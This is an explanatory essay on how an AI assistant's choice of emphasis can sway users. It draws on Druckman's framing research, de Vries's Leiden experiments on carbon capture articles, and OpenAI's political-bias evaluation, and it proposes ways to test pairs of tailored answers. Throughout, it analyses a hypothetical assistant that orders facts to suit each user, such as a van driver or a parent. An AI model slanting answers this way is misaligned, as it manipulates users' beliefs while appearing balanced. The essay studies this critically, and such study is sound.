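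Given both results, the swapped answers may not reverse anyone's opinion in practice, because the father could recognise an argument he dislikes and become firmer in his support. The matched answers would not meet this resistance, because people check a frame against what they already think and accept one that agrees with it. The defences Druckman describes therefore give the van driver the least protection against an answer chosen to suit her, and they do little to protect the undecided residents.

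Druckman found that emphasis affected readers' opinions more when it came from a trusted source. On a seven-point scale, tolerance of the Klan rally differed by 1.66 points between readers of the two *New York Times* articles, but by only 0.06 between readers of the two *National Enquirer* articles. He thinks following a credible source's emphasis can be a form of competent learning.

That is sensible as long as the source's emphasis depends on the issue. Suppose the van driver thinks it equally likely that the charge would be a large or a small burden on drivers in general. She believes that the assistant opens with cost 80% of the time when the burden is large and 20% of the time when it is small. When it opens with cost, the odds that the burden is large become:

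1 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4 to 1

If the assistant opens with cost for every van driver, however large the burden, both probabilities are 1 and the odds should stay even. The order then reflects only the fact that she drives a van. She has reasoned correctly from a false assumption about how the assistant chose its opening, and she could not discover the error from the answer.

Flusberg and colleagues also take a favourable view of readers, and see framing effects as sensible responses to different information. They point out that framing can help people see an issue from several perspectives and reason about it better, and that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks readers must be irrational to respond to emphasis. But if the van driver and the father responded sensibly because their answers communicated different information, then they did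 not receive the same message, even though both answers listed the same facts.

So an assistant may mislead even competent readers. Druckman's test concerns what happens in the reader's mind, but an assistant could choose an emphasis because it knows that this reader will think it over and find it compelling. A full test would also cover why the assistant chose it.

### When readers feel manipulated

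*Pitfalls in the communication about CO2 capture and storage* (de Vries, 2014) reports two experiments with students at Leiden University on how readers regard such choices. Carbon capture and storage traps carbon dioxide from power plants and industry and stores it underground. This helps to limit global warming but could make groundwater more acidic if the gas leaks.

In the first experiment, 120 students read one of five versions of a news agency article. One version mentioned only the climate benefit, and another only the groundwater risk. Two mentioned both but stressed one, and the fifth was balanced. The students rated how far they thought the article was biased or partial, told only one side of the story, or kept information from them. On a scale of perceived manipulation from 1 to 7, the balanced article averaged 3.83 and the other four averaged between 4.93 and 5.15. Among those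 four, mentioning the opposing consideration made no detectable difference. An article that included the groundwater risk but stressed the climate benefit scored 5.10, almost the same as one that left the risk out.

The second experiment, with 139 students, compared three articles that mentioned both considerations. One stressed the advantage, and the other two were balanced but presented the considerations in opposite orders. Some students believed that a news agency had written the article, and others that an oil and gas company had. All the students also rated how legitimate the article's treatment of the issue was, from 1 to 9.

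| Article | Manipulation, news agency | Manipulation, oil company | Legitimacy, news agency | Legitimacy, oil company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses the advantage | 4.60 | 4.92 | 5.50 | 5.70 |
| Balanced, advantage first | 3.75 | 4.07 | 6.43 | 6.18 |
| Balanced, disadvantage first | 2.71 | 3.93 | 7.21 | 5.93 |

Students found the slanted article more manipulative than the balanced ones whether it came from the company or the news agency, but they considered it less legitimate only when it came from the news agency. De Vries attributes this to people expecting a company to promote its investments and a news agency to be impartial. The more manipulative students thought an article was, the less legitimate they considered it, and this relationship was stronger for the news agency (a correlation of −0.74, compared with −0.47 for the company).

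Users who think of an assistant as an impartial source would presumably judge it as these students judged the news agency, so slanting its answers may lose their trust even when each answer mentions both sides. Users who think of it as a product that tries to please them might be as forgiving as the students were with the oil company.

The table also shows a difference by order, which the analysis doesn't address because it combined the two balanced articles. When the news agency was the source, students who read the advantage first gave a manipulation rating about one point higher than those who read the disadvantage first (the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.32). With 23 students in each group and no prediction beforehand, this is only suggestive, but it is the closest match here to two answers with the same contents in a different order. The students also felt that both balanced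 articles leaned towards the advantages, perhaps because the introduction presented the technology as a way to meet climate targets, and opening with the disadvantage may have offset that lean.

These findings count only partly against the idea that readers can judge a frame competently. Students noticed the slant, and in the second experiment it had no detectable effect on their attitudes to the technology. Readers can also feel manipulated by an honest article, and de Vries expects that people with strongly negative views might dismiss any argument on the other side as manipulative.

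If so, user complaints would be a poor way to find the problem. The van driver might object to an answer that opens with air quality but be satisfied with one that opens with cost, although both would move her by 0.6 points. The students had no known stake in the technology, and nobody had chosen the article to suit them, so the experiments can't show whether people notice a slant in their own favour.

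### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write standards for this. The most specific is in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which lists five forms of political bias. In one of them, asymmetric coverage, answers "selectively emphasize one perspective or omit others" when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for one side. OpenAI recognises that such bias can occur "even when individual facts are correct".

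Another of the five is user escalation, which is language that "mirrors and amplifies the political stance" in the user's prompt. The matched answers do something similar when they move the father from +0.3 to +0.9, although OpenAI's definition concerns a stance the user has expressed, not a job or an illness in the family. OpenAI would let a model mirror the user's tone, but the model's "reasoning, coverage, and factual grounding must remain neutral". By that standard, the assistant could write to the van driver the way people at her depot talk, but it should not give air quality less attention because of her job.

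A commentator for NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects to the assumption that presenting both sides is unbiased: "I don't need both sides of flat earth theory or holocaust denial." The objection is right about questions of fact, and OpenAI's definition partly allows for it by requiring balance only where several viewpoints are legitimate. Much then depends on who decides which viewpoints are legitimate. Distinguishing facts from values helps, because people can agree entirely about what a policy would do and still hold several legitimate views about whether to adopt it.

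OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from different political perspectives. A language model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that bias was infrequent and mild, though emotionally charged questions increased it, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are slanted.

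The method is also better at detecting bias within one answer than bias between two, because the grader scores one response at a time. Both answers about the congestion charge might score well, since each includes every consideration, and neither score would show that the order depended on the user. Comparing answers to the five questions on a topic would not isolate the effect of the user either, because the questions differ. One of OpenAI's examples asks about the biggest costs of an open border, and a good answer to that question should mention costs. A test of the user's effect would have to keep the question the same and change the information about the user.

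Having a developer's own model judge its other models also carries some risk, because the models may share blind spots. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of whether models follow their developers' published rules, partly addresses this. It first uses a judge from the same developer as the model being tested, then adds judges from other organisations.

OpenAI's general rules are broader. OpenAI describes one principle of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as a commitment to keep ChatGPT objective by default "with the user in control". In an earlier section of the *Model Spec* (2025), the company promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or to undermine human autonomy. That promise would cover a lobby group that used an assistant to find the most effective emphasis for each voter. It less clearly covers the two answers about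 the congestion charge, where nobody is trying to change the result and the slant comes from an attempt to be helpful.

Anthropic has published a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it plays a crucial role in training and that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A developer that trains models on its written principles can therefore influence what those models emphasize before any user asks about a congestion charge. People have to examine the answers to find out whether a principle has had the intended effect.

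### Checking a pair of answers

The most direct check is to swap the answers. Researchers would recruit van drivers and parents of children with asthma, randomly give each person one of the two answers, and then ask their opinion of the charge. If van drivers oppose it and parents support it whichever answer they read, the disagreement comes from the readers, and the tailoring has had little effect. If van drivers who read about air quality first support the charge while those who read about cost first oppose it, the two answers lead the same kind of person to different conclusions.

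The researchers should also ask everyone to estimate how far fumes would fall. If the estimates depend on which answer people read, the emphasis has affected their beliefs about a matter of fact, and appealing to the user's values can't justify that.

A user can try a rough version of this herself by asking the same question in a new conversation without mentioning her job, or by asking how the answer would begin for someone whose child has asthma. She doesn't need to decide which answer is neutral. If the second answer changes her opinion, she has learned that her first opinion depended on the first answer's emphasis, and she can now weigh both.

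Another check is to have people who don't know who asked the question each read one of the answers and say whether it recommends the charge, advises against it or does neither. With 100 readers for each answer, the standard error of the difference between two percentages is at most about seven points. So if 60 readers think the van driver's answer advises against the charge and only 25 think the father's does, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The answers would then in effect have conclusions, even if they don't state them. Finding no clear difference would be less informative, because a stranger may see no recommendation in an answer that strongly influences a van driver.

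Each answer should also describe the other side's main consideration in enough detail for the reader to weigh it. An answer to a van driver can reasonably spend longer on cost, but it has to do more than mention air quality, since the Leiden students judged an article that mentioned both sides just as manipulative as one that left a side out. If her answer ends with "air quality may also improve", she can't judge how much the improvement matters. If it includes the estimate that fumes should fall by about 10%, and explains that children with asthma who live near busy roads stand to gain most, she can decide whether that is worth £200 a month to her.
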